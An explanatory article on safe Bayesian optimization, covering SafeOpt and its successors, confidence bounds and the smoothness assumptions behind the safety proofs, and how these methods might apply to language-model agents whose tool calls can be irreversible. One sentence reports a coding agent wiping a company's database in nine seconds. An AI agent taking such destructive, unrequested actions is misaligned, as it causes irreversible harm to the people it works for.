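# Safe Bayesian optimization and language-model agents that take irreversible actions

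## Learning by trial when a trial can do harm

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for improving a machine or process by trial and error while avoiding any trial that would break a safety limit. Engineers have used it to tune quadrotor drones, legged robots and electric drives. It is a branch of Bayesian optimization (BO), which uses a statistical model fitted to earlier trials to choose the next trial of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. BO has roots in the 1960s. Sui and colleagues posed the safe version of the problem in 2015 and introduced an algorithm for it called SafeOpt. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) credits Berkenkamp and colleagues with bringing the idea into control and robotics in 2016.

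A similar problem now arises in software. Language models work as agents that issue commands to other programs, and some of those commands, such as deleting a database, are irreversible. Whether methods built for robots can help these agents depends on what the methods assume, which is easiest to see on a small machine.

### Tuning one number

Stenger and colleagues explain Bayesian optimization with the example of a cart that balances a pendulum. A controller pushes the cart back and forth to keep the hinged pendulum upright while the cart follows sudden jumps in its target position. The push is a weighted sum of four measurements of the system, and the weights are the controller's gains. Three gains are fixed, and the task is to find the best value of the fourth between −10 and −2.

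To try a gain, the engineer runs the system for 30 seconds and computes a cost from the recording. The cost is the average deviation from where the system should be, plus a penalty for the controller's effort, and lower is better. The method doesn't need a formula that turns a gain into a cost, and Stenger and colleagues deliberately leave out the equations of motion because the method never uses them. Two runs with the same gain give slightly different costs because disturbances and starting conditions vary. Each run on a real plant also takes time and causes wear, as Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, so the fewer runs the better.

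Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes Bayesian optimization (BO) as best suited to problems where one evaluation takes minutes or hours, the budget is typically a few hundred evaluations at most, and there are fewer than about 20 numbers to choose. Agnihotri and Batra (2020), in *Exploring Bayesian Optimization*, compare it to prospecting for gold along a line. Every hole costs money, and the prospector wants only the richest spot, because finding it takes fewer holes than accurately mapping the whole field.

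The procedure fits a model to the results so far, uses the model to pick the next trial, runs that trial, adds the result to the data, and repeats.

In control work the model is nearly always a Gaussian process (GP). For each untried gain, a GP gives a predicted value and an uncertainty, and both depend on how similar that gain is to the gains already tried. The measure of similarity is a function called the kernel. As Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, explain, the kernel is where the modeller's assumptions about the unknown function enter. A very common choice is

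k = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between two gains and ℓ is the lengthscale. The kernel equals 1 when the two gains coincide and sinks towards 0 as they move apart. The lengthscale sets how far similarity reaches. With a short one, a trial carries information about its immediate neighbours only; with a long one, it carries information about gains a good way off.

This made-up example has a single trial and replaces the cost with a score, so that higher is better. The score is scaled so that, before any trial, the model expects 0 at every gain with a standard deviation of 1. The lengthscale is one unit of gain. A noise-free trial at a gain of −6 gives a score of 2. Frazier's formulas then predict a score of 2k at another gain, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²), where k is the model's prior correlation between the scores at the two gains. If the model is right, the true score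 lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction with 95% probability.

| Gain | Kernel value k | Predicted score | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (tried) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| −5.5 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.84 to 2.69 |
| −5 | 0.61 | 1.21 | −0.35 to 2.77 |
| −4 | 0.14 | 0.27 | −1.67 to 2.21 |

The band has no width at the tried gain. It widens further away, and the prediction returns to 0, the value the model started from.

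A simple rule for picking the next trial is to take the gain with the highest upper limit, which is the prediction plus some multiple of the uncertainty. (For a cost, where lower is better, the rule takes the gain with the lowest value of the prediction minus that multiple.) The upper limit can be high because the prediction is good or because little is known about the gain, and this is how BO trades off exploiting against exploring. Among the four gains in the table, −5 has the highest upper limit, 2.77, so it is tried next, although its predicted score is well below the best score observed so far.

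Stenger and colleagues used a more elaborate rule for the same purpose on the pendulum. After three random trials, their model predicted low costs for gains near −10, where it had no data and so was very uncertain, and the next trial used exactly −10. By the tenth step, the model had located the best gain accurately despite a good deal of measurement noise.

The edges of the band are confidence bounds, the upper and lower limits that the true function stays between with a stated probability. In general, they lie at the prediction plus or minus β standard deviations, so a larger β gives a wider, more cautious band. The 95% in the table applies to one gain at a time, which is not enough for safety proofs. Fiedler and colleagues state the requirement as a band that contains the function at every setting and after every trial at once, with a probability the user chooses in advance.

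### Known limits, limits on the answer, limits on every trial

The algorithm described so far can still try a gain that makes the pendulum fall over. Engineers add limits to prevent this, but the word "constraint" covers three different problems. Stenger and colleagues observe that earlier reviews tended to overlook or conflate them.

A constraint is easiest to handle when it is known, meaning that a calculation can check whether a setting satisfies it without running a trial. Examples are the range from −10 to −2 and a stability condition that an engineer has derived on paper. The algorithm excludes every setting that fails the check and otherwise runs as before.

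Often, though, only a run can show whether a setting satisfies the constraints. Suppose the aim is to minimise a controller's energy consumption. With no other requirement, the search would set all the gains to zero, because a controller that does nothing uses no energy. The engineer therefore limits the tracking error, which is as unknown for an untried setting as its energy use. In constrained BO, a second GP usually models this constraint function, and the algorithm favours settings that probably comply. Trials along the way may still break the limit, since only the final answer must satisfy it. This is sensible when a bad trial wastes only time.

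Constrained BO requires the constraint to hold only at the end of the search, so it is unsuitable for a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value. Safe BO requires the constraint to hold at every trial, usually with high probability. Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*.

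In the standard formulation, an unknown constraint function gives the safety margin of each choice, and a choice is safe if that margin is at or above a threshold h. The algorithm does not know which choices are truly safe, so it keeps a safe set of the choices it can currently certify and picks the next trial only from that set. It usually certifies a choice if the lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of the safety margin, is at or above h.

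Constraint and objective can be the same function, as when a controller's performance must never fall below some minimum. If the lowest tolerable score in the table is 0, ordinary BO would still test −5, where the predicted score is 1.21. Safe BO would rule out −5 because the lower limit there is −0.35, but it would allow −5.5, where the lower limit is 0.84. Doubling the lengthscale to two units, with no new data, changes the band at −5 to 0.84 to 2.69, and safe BO would then allow −5. The lengthscale is an assumption about how quickly the score can vary with the gain, and much of the trouble with safe BO starts with that assumption.

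### Agents and actions that cannot be undone

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A language-model agent is therefore a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a single command to outside software together with its arguments, such as "delete" and the name of the file to delete.

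An action is irreversible if whoever took it cannot restore the earlier state with the means available to them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into classes by how far they can be undone and sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime.

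Ordinary office work can fail any of these. Deleting a database is irreversible if no backup exists, and it can happen quickly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes how the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Paying an invoice leaves a complete record, but the payer gets the money back only if the recipient or a bank cooperates. Once someone has read an email, deleting the stored copy does not undo that.

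Whether an action counts as irreversible can be a matter of judgement. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents carry out tasks, also counts an action as irreversible when a remedy exists but its cost is prohibitive. It distinguishes between an agent's context (the accumulated text it works from) and the changes the agent has made in the outside world. The operator can always roll back the context by cutting the text off at an earlier point, but this does not undo outside changes such as a sent email.

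Anthropic found that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. This estimate is rough because a Claude model classified the calls one at a time without seeing the whole task, and some of the calls may have been simulations with no real effect. The data also cover only one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering. The figure suggests that irreversible calls are a small share of what agents do, but it does not measure the damage they cause, and one call was enough to wipe the database.

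### Four assumptions

Safe BO is impossible without assumptions, because an algorithm that has no information about an untried setting cannot guarantee that the setting is safe. According to Fiedler and colleagues and Stenger and colleagues, the standard approach relies on the following assumptions.

1. There is a safe seed, a choice known to be safe before the first trial. In the example above, the model with no data has a band from −1.96 to 1.96 at every gain. The lower limit is below 0 everywhere, so the safe set is empty and the search cannot begin. For the pendulum, a gain that an engineer has already run without trouble would do.

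2. The constraint function is smooth, so that similar choices have similar safety margins. Proofs express this with a Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the function can change per unit of distance between choices, or with an RKHS norm, a number that measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. Some upper limit on one or both has to come from outside the data.

3. Each trial returns a measurement of the safety margin. It may be noisy, within limits, but it has to show how close the trial came to the threshold. A reactor's peak temperature does this. A report that nothing exploded carries much less information.

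4. A trial leaves the conditions for the next one unchanged. Every 30-second run of the pendulum is a fresh test of the same function, and what the cart did in the last run has no bearing on what a given gain will do in the next. Stenger and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a sequence of decisions and each action affects the states that come after it. Tuning a fixed controller turns a problem that unfolds over time into a static one. Wear on the motors already strains the assumption, and there are variants of BO for functions that drift.

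All four assumptions make sense for a dial on a machine. An agent instead chooses tool calls, whose names and arguments are text, and which act on a file system, a mailbox or a bank account that other people are also using. Safe BO's guarantees can apply to such an agent only if some calls are known to be harmless at the outset, similar calls do similar amounts of harm, someone can measure how close a call came to doing harm, and conditions stay the same for the next call after the agent has acted.

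## How SafeOpt enlarges the set of permitted trials

An algorithm that may run only certified trials starts with very few of them, often just one. SafeOpt uses the results of permitted trials to certify neighbouring ones. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), with both medical and robotic applications in mind. A physician who stimulates an injured spinal cord through implanted electrodes can choose among many stimulation patterns, some of which cause pain. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so the physician can start near patterns known to be harmless and gradually move away from them.

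In the original version, one function f is both the objective and the constraint. The user supplies a finite list of choices, a GP, a Lipschitz constant L, the threshold h, and a seed set containing at least one safe choice.

### One round of the algorithm

Each round has five steps.

1. **Update the bounds.** The GP gives every choice x a new confidence interval, with a β large enough for the smoothness assumption in use. SafeOpt keeps only the part of this interval that overlaps with all earlier intervals for the same choice. The lower bound l(x) can therefore only rise, and the upper bound u(x) can only fall. For a choice in the seed set the lower bound starts at h, because the user has vouched for it.

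2. **Enlarge the safe set.** A new choice x′ joins the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two. The function cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance. So even if its value at x is as low as l(x), its value at x′ is still at or above h.

3. **Find the possible maximizers.** These are the safe choices whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. If the bounds are right, every other safe choice is worse than one the algorithm already has.

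4. **Find the possible expanders.** A safe choice x is a possible expander if at least one x′ outside the safe set satisfies u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. In other words, the safe set would grow if f turned out to be as high at x as the model allows.

5. **Run a trial.** Among the possible maximizers and possible expanders, SafeOpt tries the choice with the widest interval, u(x) − l(x), and adds the result to its data.

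The safe set never shrinks, because lower bounds never fall. It may stay the same for several rounds while repeated trials narrow the intervals, and then grow again. The user can stop once no possible maximizer or expander has an interval wider than a chosen tolerance ε, and then select the safe choice with the highest lower bound.

Trying expanders can help SafeOpt find better values of f, even when the expanders themselves have poor ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the safe choice with the highest upper bound. They ran both algorithms on 100 random functions, from 100 safe starting points per function, with 100 trials per run. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it neglected mediocre choices at the edge of the safe set, and trials at those choices were needed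 to certify anything beyond them.

### A worked example

Suppose the choices lie on a line from 1 to 10, the threshold is 0, L is 1 and the seed is x = 2. The score to be maximized is a separate function from the safety margin, which a later version of the algorithm allows. It peaks near x = 8.5.

Before any trial, the lower bound at the seed is 0, so the safe set contains only x = 2. A few trials there raise the lower bound to 1.5. The safe-set rule then certifies every choice within 1.5 of the seed, which means everything up to 3.5. Here are some made-up bounds on the safety margin at this point.

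| Choice | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Would certify up to, if the upper bound were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 3.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

The choice x = 1 is safe but not a possible expander, because even the most favourable result there would not add any new choices to the safe set. The other three choices are possible expanders. If no possible maximizer has a wider interval, SafeOpt tries 3.5, at the edge of the safe set.

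If this trial raises the lower bound at 3.5 to 1.0, the safe set extends to 4.5. Later steps are shorter because the margin is falling. A lower bound of 0.4 at 4.5 extends the safe set to 4.9, and a lower bound of 0.15 at 4.9 extends it to 5.05.

The true margin, which the algorithm doesn't know, is negative between 5.2 and 7. It is 0 at 5.2, so at any x to the left it can be at most 5.2 − x. A valid lower bound at x can't exceed that, so no trial on the left can certify anything beyond 5.2. The choices around 8.5 may be safe and may score much better, but SafeOpt will never try them, however many trials it runs.

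The search can reach the region beyond 7 only if the user can supply a second seed there or the experimenter can abort a trial that is going wrong. *GoSafe* (2021), an extension of SafeOpt, is based on aborting such trials.

The example needs a score separate from the margin. The margin is 0 at 7, and 8.5 is 1.5 away, so with L = 1 the margin at 8.5 is at most 1.5. If the margin were also the score, 8.5 could not score higher than the seed.

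### What the theorem guarantees

Since SafeOpt can't cross such gaps, Sui and colleagues do not compare it with the best safe choice overall. Their benchmark is the best choice that is safely reachable from the seed. To define it, they suppose that an algorithm can learn f to within ε at every choice in its safe set, but no more accurately. From a set S, such an algorithm can certify a choice x if some x′ in S satisfies

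f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

We get the reachable set by adding all such choices to S and repeating until no new ones qualify. In the example, with a tolerance of 0.1, this set ends at 5.1 or earlier.

The theorem assumes that every choice in the seed set is safe, that f really has Lipschitz constant L, that its RKHS norm is below a known limit, and that the noise is bounded. For any failure probability δ that the user picks, both of the following then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

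- every trial, from the first one on, has a value of at least h;
- after at most t* trials, the algorithm's answer is within ε of the best value in the reachable set.

With β counted in standard deviations, t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε².

N is the number of choices that would be reachable without noise, and C is a constant that depends on the noise level. γ is the most information that t* trials could provide about f under the model. β and γ can grow as trials accumulate.

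The proof considers the periods between enlargements of the safe set. In each period, every trial goes to the point with the widest remaining interval, so the widths shrink. Once all the possible expanders have intervals narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or the algorithm has certified as safe every point it can reach. The same argument, applied to the possible maximizers, shows that the algorithm's answer is nearly the best in the safe set. A known limit on how slowly the widths can shrink then gives t*.

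The second guarantee is weak in practice. With 100 reachable choices, a tolerance of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, on a scale where the GP's initial standard deviation is 1, the right-hand side is about 17,500. Multiplying by β²γ makes t* larger still, far beyond the usual budget of a few hundred trials. The bound describes the worst case, and SafeOpt did well in experiments with 100 trials. But an engineer who runs only 50 has no useful proof that the answer is good, even though the proof of safety still applies if its assumptions hold.

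Sui and colleagues also tested the algorithm on recorded data: film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, and measurements of muscle activity from 351 spinal stimulations in rats with spinal cord injuries. On both, ordinary BO soon made unsafe choices, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and made them only very rarely. However, nothing ensures that real ratings or muscle activity have the smoothness that the theorem assumes.

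### Several constraints, and no Lipschitz constant

Using one function to measure both performance and safety works better for a patient's comfort than for a robot's controller. A controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot and exceed its input limits. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore gave each constraint its own function, for example the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during a run. They called the algorithm SafeOpt-MC, for multiple constraints, and tested it on a quadrotor.

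With several constraints, the steps stay almost the same. A choice enters the safe set only if the rule certifies it for every constraint. The performance bounds determine the possible maximizers, and the constraint bounds determine the possible expanders. The algorithm then tries the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions. The theorem still holds, but the limit on the number of trials changes because each trial now produces several measurements.

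Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped L, the assumed limit on how fast a safety margin can change, because engineers rarely know it. If L is too large, the safe set hardly grows, and if it is too small, the algorithm may try something unsafe. The kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness, and they find it more intuitive to specify than L. Their practical version certifies the seed set and every choice whose lower bounds are all at or above the threshold, the same rule applied earlier to the pendulum gains. Sui and colleagues had mentioned this option, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) had used it with a single constraint.

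Dropping L does not affect the safety guarantee, since a valid lower bound at a choice is enough to show that the choice is safe. But it makes the other half of the theorem, that the algorithm will explore everything it could safely reach, hard to prove. Safety now also depends entirely on the kernel and β. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments because the theoretical value can be too cautious to be practical. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that fixed values like this invalidate the proof.

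Finding the possible expanders without L also takes more computation. For each candidate, the algorithm has to add an imaginary favourable result to the data and count how many new choices the model would then certify. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) avoids this exact search. During expansion, its algorithm considers only safe choices whose lower bound is close to the threshold and tries the most uncertain of them.

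SafeOpt-MC can also account for conditions that the algorithm doesn't control, such as a robot's battery level. Results under one condition then help set the bounds under another. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm has at least one certified choice for each condition that comes up. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that if it has none, it could stop and request help from an expert.

### Expansion first, optimization second

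SafeOpt-MC compares the widths of intervals for different quantities. If performance is a gripping force and the constraint is a temperature, the units determine which interval is wider. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the comparison.

The StageOpt algorithm has two stages. In the first, it ignores performance and tries only possible expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one. Once the expanders' confidence intervals are narrow enough, or the time set aside for expansion runs out, it switches to ordinary BO inside the safe set. The first stage has a guarantee on how much of the reachable set the algorithm certifies as safe, and the second has one on how close its answer is to the best choice in the certified set.

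Separate stages also help when safety and performance need different measurements. In a clinical trial, the staff could use the first stage only to ask whether a stimulation is comfortable. The second stage can use any optimizer, including one that learns from a patient's preference between two treatments instead of a numerical score.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25-by-25 grid of choices. They made the safety functions vary only a tenth as much as performance, a mismatch that StageOpt is designed to handle. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good choices sooner. With a single safety function, the two performed similarly.

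StageOpt also chose electrode patterns for a tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain the ability to grip. It chose no unsafe patterns in 564 trials over ten weeks. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region. It took about 400 trials for its patterns to become clearly better than the physicians' best choice. The method assumed that the patient's response to stimulation would not improve during those ten weeks, even though the treatment was meant to improve it.

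### Expanding only where the optimizer wants to go

Most of the edge of a safe set may be irrelevant to the best choice. If the best score in the worked example were at 3, SafeOpt could still run trials at 4.5 and 4.9 to find where the safe region ends. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), an algorithm designed to avoid such trials.

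GoOSE is an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that doesn't account for safety. It uses lower bounds, as SafeOpt does, to define a pessimistic set of choices that are certified as safe, and upper bounds to define an optimistic set of every choice that could still turn out to be safely reachable. The optimizer suggests a choice from the optimistic set. If the suggestion is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE allows the trial. If not, GoOSE runs safe trials that are informative about the suggestion, usually at choices that lie towards it, until it can certify the suggestion or the suggestion drops out of the optimistic set. If the suggestion drops out, the optimizer has to suggest something else.

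If the best score were at 3, GoOSE would not need to expand further once it had certified 3. If the best score were at 8.5, it would expand towards 5.2 and then rule out 8.5, because even the upper bounds would no longer allow a safe route across the gap. GoOSE needs fewer trials than SafeOpt, but it can't reach any point that SafeOpt couldn't eventually reach.

Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on random functions in one and two dimensions. It approached the best reachable value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, and the difference was larger in two dimensions, where more of the safe set's edge is irrelevant to finding the optimum.

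On a related problem, finding a safe path across a map, GoOSE needed fewer samples than an earlier algorithm that explores safely but can't aim for a destination. It needed 2.5 times fewer on 800 artificial maps. On terrain maps of Mars, where a simulated rover had to avoid steep slopes, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30.0% of the earlier algorithm's samples and 12.7% of its exploration cost. These figures don't show how many trials GoOSE would save when tuning a machine. In the worst case it saves nothing, because its guarantee allows as many safety measurements as exploring the whole reachable set would take.

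In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues also departed from the theory by fixing β at 3 and using the GP's confidence intervals in place of a Lipschitz constant, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done.

### What safe exploration costs

Regret measures how much worse a search does than an ideal one. Simple regret is the gap between the final answer and the best possible choice. Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps for all the trials. An engineer who tunes a machine before selling it mostly cares about simple regret. In a drug trial, every participant receives one of the doses being tried, so cumulative regret matters too.

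For common kernels, ordinary BO is guaranteed sublinear cumulative regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial tends to zero. The guarantees for SafeOpt, SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt cover only the final answer. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, attribute this to the expansion of the safe set, which is pure exploration and may require many trials at choices that perform badly.

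The problem is easier if increasing one variable always increases the danger. For example, many drugs become more toxic as the dose rises, and a robot becomes more dangerous as it performs a task faster. An earlier paper, *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022), assumes that there is such a variable and that its lowest setting is safe whatever the values of the other variables. If a dose is safe for a given type of patient, every lower dose is then safe too. There can be no gap like the one between 5.2 and 7, and every safe dose can be reached by starting at the lowest and increasing it.

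The algorithm is simpler as a result, because it doesn't have to track possible expanders. For each type of patient, it finds the highest dose whose upper bound on toxicity is within the limit. It then tries the most uncertain of these doses. Losalka and Scarlett proved sublinear regret, but only when the same function is both objective and constraint.

Their 2024 paper removes that restriction. Only the safety function has to be monotone, while performance can go up and down freely. This fits combinations of drugs, which may work best at a moderate dose. The new algorithm, M-SafeOpt, discards settings of the other variables that couldn't beat the best known choice even under favourable assumptions. It raises the dose only where a higher dose might give a better result than the best one found so far. After T trials, its cumulative regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

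(1 + L_f / L_g) · (β_g √(Tγ_g) + β_f √(Tγ_f)),

where f stands for performance and g for toxicity. L_f is the fastest rate at which performance can rise with the dose, and L_g is the slowest rate at which toxicity rises. With the kernel used for the pendulum, γ grows so slowly that the average regret per trial tends to zero.

The problem is hard when the ratio L_f / L_g is large. If toxicity barely changes with the dose, a small uncertainty about toxicity leaves a large uncertainty about the highest safe dose. If performance also rises steeply with the dose, stopping a little too early loses a lot of performance. Losalka and Scarlett argue that some limits of this kind are unavoidable in general. M-SafeOpt also needs both rates, or at least safe estimates of them, so it still depends on outside knowledge about smoothness.

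In a simulated trial of two drugs and on an artificial function with several peaks, M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe choices, and its average regret fell as the theory predicts. SafeOpt-MC kept testing poor choices near the edge of the safe set, and its average regret did not fall in the same way. It still did well on a measure that counts only the best choices found, so its extra regret came from the poor choices it tested along the way.

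Such a result may not require monotonicity. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves sublinear cumulative regret for a reinforcement learning algorithm that stays within a safety budget throughout. The algorithm relies on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is available before learning starts, and on a pessimistic estimate of the harm that policy would do. It has no separate phase of pure expansion.

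## What the smoothness assumption must supply, and how it fails

The algorithms described so far must all be given an assumption about how fast a safety margin can change. If that assumption is wrong, the proof of safety doesn't apply, and the first sign of the error may be an unsafe trial.

### Why "smooth" has to be a number

Suppose a noise-free trial at x = 2 gives a safety margin of 1.5. Without an assumption about smoothness, the margin at 2.01 could be anything. More trials don't help, because for any finite list of results and any untried choice, some function matches every result and falls below the threshold at that choice.

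A proof needs a specific limit on how fast the function can change, because it has to establish how far from a tried choice the margin is guaranteed to stay above the threshold. Smoothness in the everyday sense doesn't provide this limit, since a function with no jumps or corners can still drop from 1.5 to −1 and climb back to 1.5 between 2 and 2.01. That function must change at a rate of at least 500 per unit somewhere, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 rules it out.

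In the worked example, the threshold is 0, the lower bound at the seed, x = 2, is 1.5, and the true L is 1, so SafeOpt's safe-set rule certifies everything up to 2 + 1.5 / 1 = 3.5. If the engineer believes that L is 0.4, the same rule certifies everything up to 2 + 1.5 / 0.4 = 5.75. The true margin is negative between 5.2 and 7, so the certified choices between 5.2 and 5.75 are unsafe, and the next trial could be one of them.

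With L overstated as 5, the rule certifies settings only up to 2.3. If the dial moves in steps of 0.5, no new setting enters the safe set, so the search never leaves the seed.

### How wide the confidence band must be

The safety proof needs a β that keeps the whole function inside SafeOpt's confidence band throughout the search, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler and colleagues use a formula that follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. For λ up to 1, it amounts to

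β = B + (R / √λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

- B is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm. It covers the error that the model could make even with perfect measurements, because the function may bend where nobody has tried it.
- R is the noise level. Measurement errors must be no more extreme than normally distributed errors with standard deviation R.
- λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes. If it equals R², the factor R / √λ is 1.
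- K is the table of kernel values between every pair of trials so far, and I is the identity matrix of the same size. The term ln det(I + K/λ) measures how much information the trials contain. It grows slowly if they repeat one choice and quickly if they are far apart.
- δ, the accepted failure probability, covers only bad luck with the noise. If B is too low, the formula guarantees nothing.

With B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, the determinant is 101 and β is 13.7 after one trial. After 20 trials, β is 14.1 if they all test the same choice, and 20.1 if they are so far apart that the kernel between them is practically 0. Published implementations of SafeOpt have typically fixed β at 2, 3 or 4 instead.

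B is the hardest of these quantities to interpret. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly speaking, this is the set of functions one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, each centred on some choice and multiplied by some weight. If f is such a sum, with weights α₁, α₂, … and centres x₁, x₂, …, its norm is

‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

A single copy of the kernel with weight 2 has a norm of 2. Sudden changes make the norm large because they require large weights of opposite sign that mostly cancel. With the kernel used for the pendulum, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one lengthscale has a norm of at least 2.3. The norm is at least 4.1 if the same fall happens over half a lengthscale, and at least 20 if it happens over a tenth.

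A limit on the norm therefore also limits steepness. With this kernel, a function whose norm is at most B cannot change by more than B/ℓ per unit of distance. The norm depends on the kernel, so changing the lengthscale changes the norm of the same function. If the assumed lengthscale is too long, the function may not belong to the space, and then no value of B is correct.

### What happened when the norm was wrong

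Fiedler and colleagues tested whether the usual shortcut of setting β = 2 matters. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 artificial data sets from each, with 100 noisy measurements per data set. The GP had the correct kernel and lengthscale. On average, a function left the band somewhere for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, but this count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

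A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, for example where the algorithm never visits. So they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, from random safe starting points, with the threshold a little below the function's average. They computed L from the function and added 10%, so L did not cause any failures.

Of the 10,000 runs, 2,862 broke the safety limit when β was set to 2. None did when β was calculated from the formula with the correct norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, but 1,338 did when the norm in the same formula was understated as 2.5.

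These figures are for the worst of 100 functions. The table also gives the averages over all 100, with 10,000 runs per function. Performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's true maximum.

| How β was set | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
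| Formula, norm 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, norm 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the norm set too low, the failure rate averaged across functions was still below the 1% that δ allows. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and one function had a failure rate of 13%. An engineer with a single machine could be working with that function.

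With the correct norm, none of the million runs broke the limit, although δ would have allowed about 10,000 to do so. The formula is therefore more conservative than it needs to be, at least on functions like these, and nearly a third of the runs never got started.

A correct norm doesn't help if the lengthscale is wrong. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues used a GP lengthscale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average, but both are far above 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the correct lengthscale made almost no difference to performance.

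SafeOpt with a fixed β has worked well on real robots. Fiedler and colleagues accept this, but conclude that such implementations are cautious and do not enforce a hard safety limit. An engineer who can accept a few crashes can adjust β until they stop, but this is impossible if the first crash destroys the machine.

### Why engineers can't supply the norm

Engineers often know how sensitive a machine is to a setting, or can find out from a simulation, but they currently can't turn that knowledge into a bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that could be used this way.

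For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that gives fast oscillations more weight than slow ones, so jagged functions have large norms. But computing the norm this way requires knowing the strength of every oscillation in an unknown function. Some formulas instead use the function's values at finitely many points, but they need exact values and in general give only lower bounds on the norm, whereas safety requires an upper bound.

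The problem attracted little attention in part because most other kernel methods don't have it. Their theory typically requires the norm to be finite, but the algorithms never use its value. SafeOpt, however, needs a value for the norm to compute its safe set.

Choosing a very high norm to be safe doesn't work either. In the experiments, doubling the correct norm kept more than two thirds of the runs from starting. Engineers also have no intuition for the scale, so they can't tell whether 20 is cautious or reckless for their machine.

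Estimating the norm from trials is circular, because each trial has to be safe and the algorithm needs the norm to determine which trials are safe. The results also can't rule out a larger norm, because the function may drop steeply between the tried choices or beyond them. The same circularity applies to estimating L.

### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues responded by removing the norm from the safety mechanism. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that no measurement error ever exceeds. After a trial at x with the measured result y, it certifies every choice x′ for which

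y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

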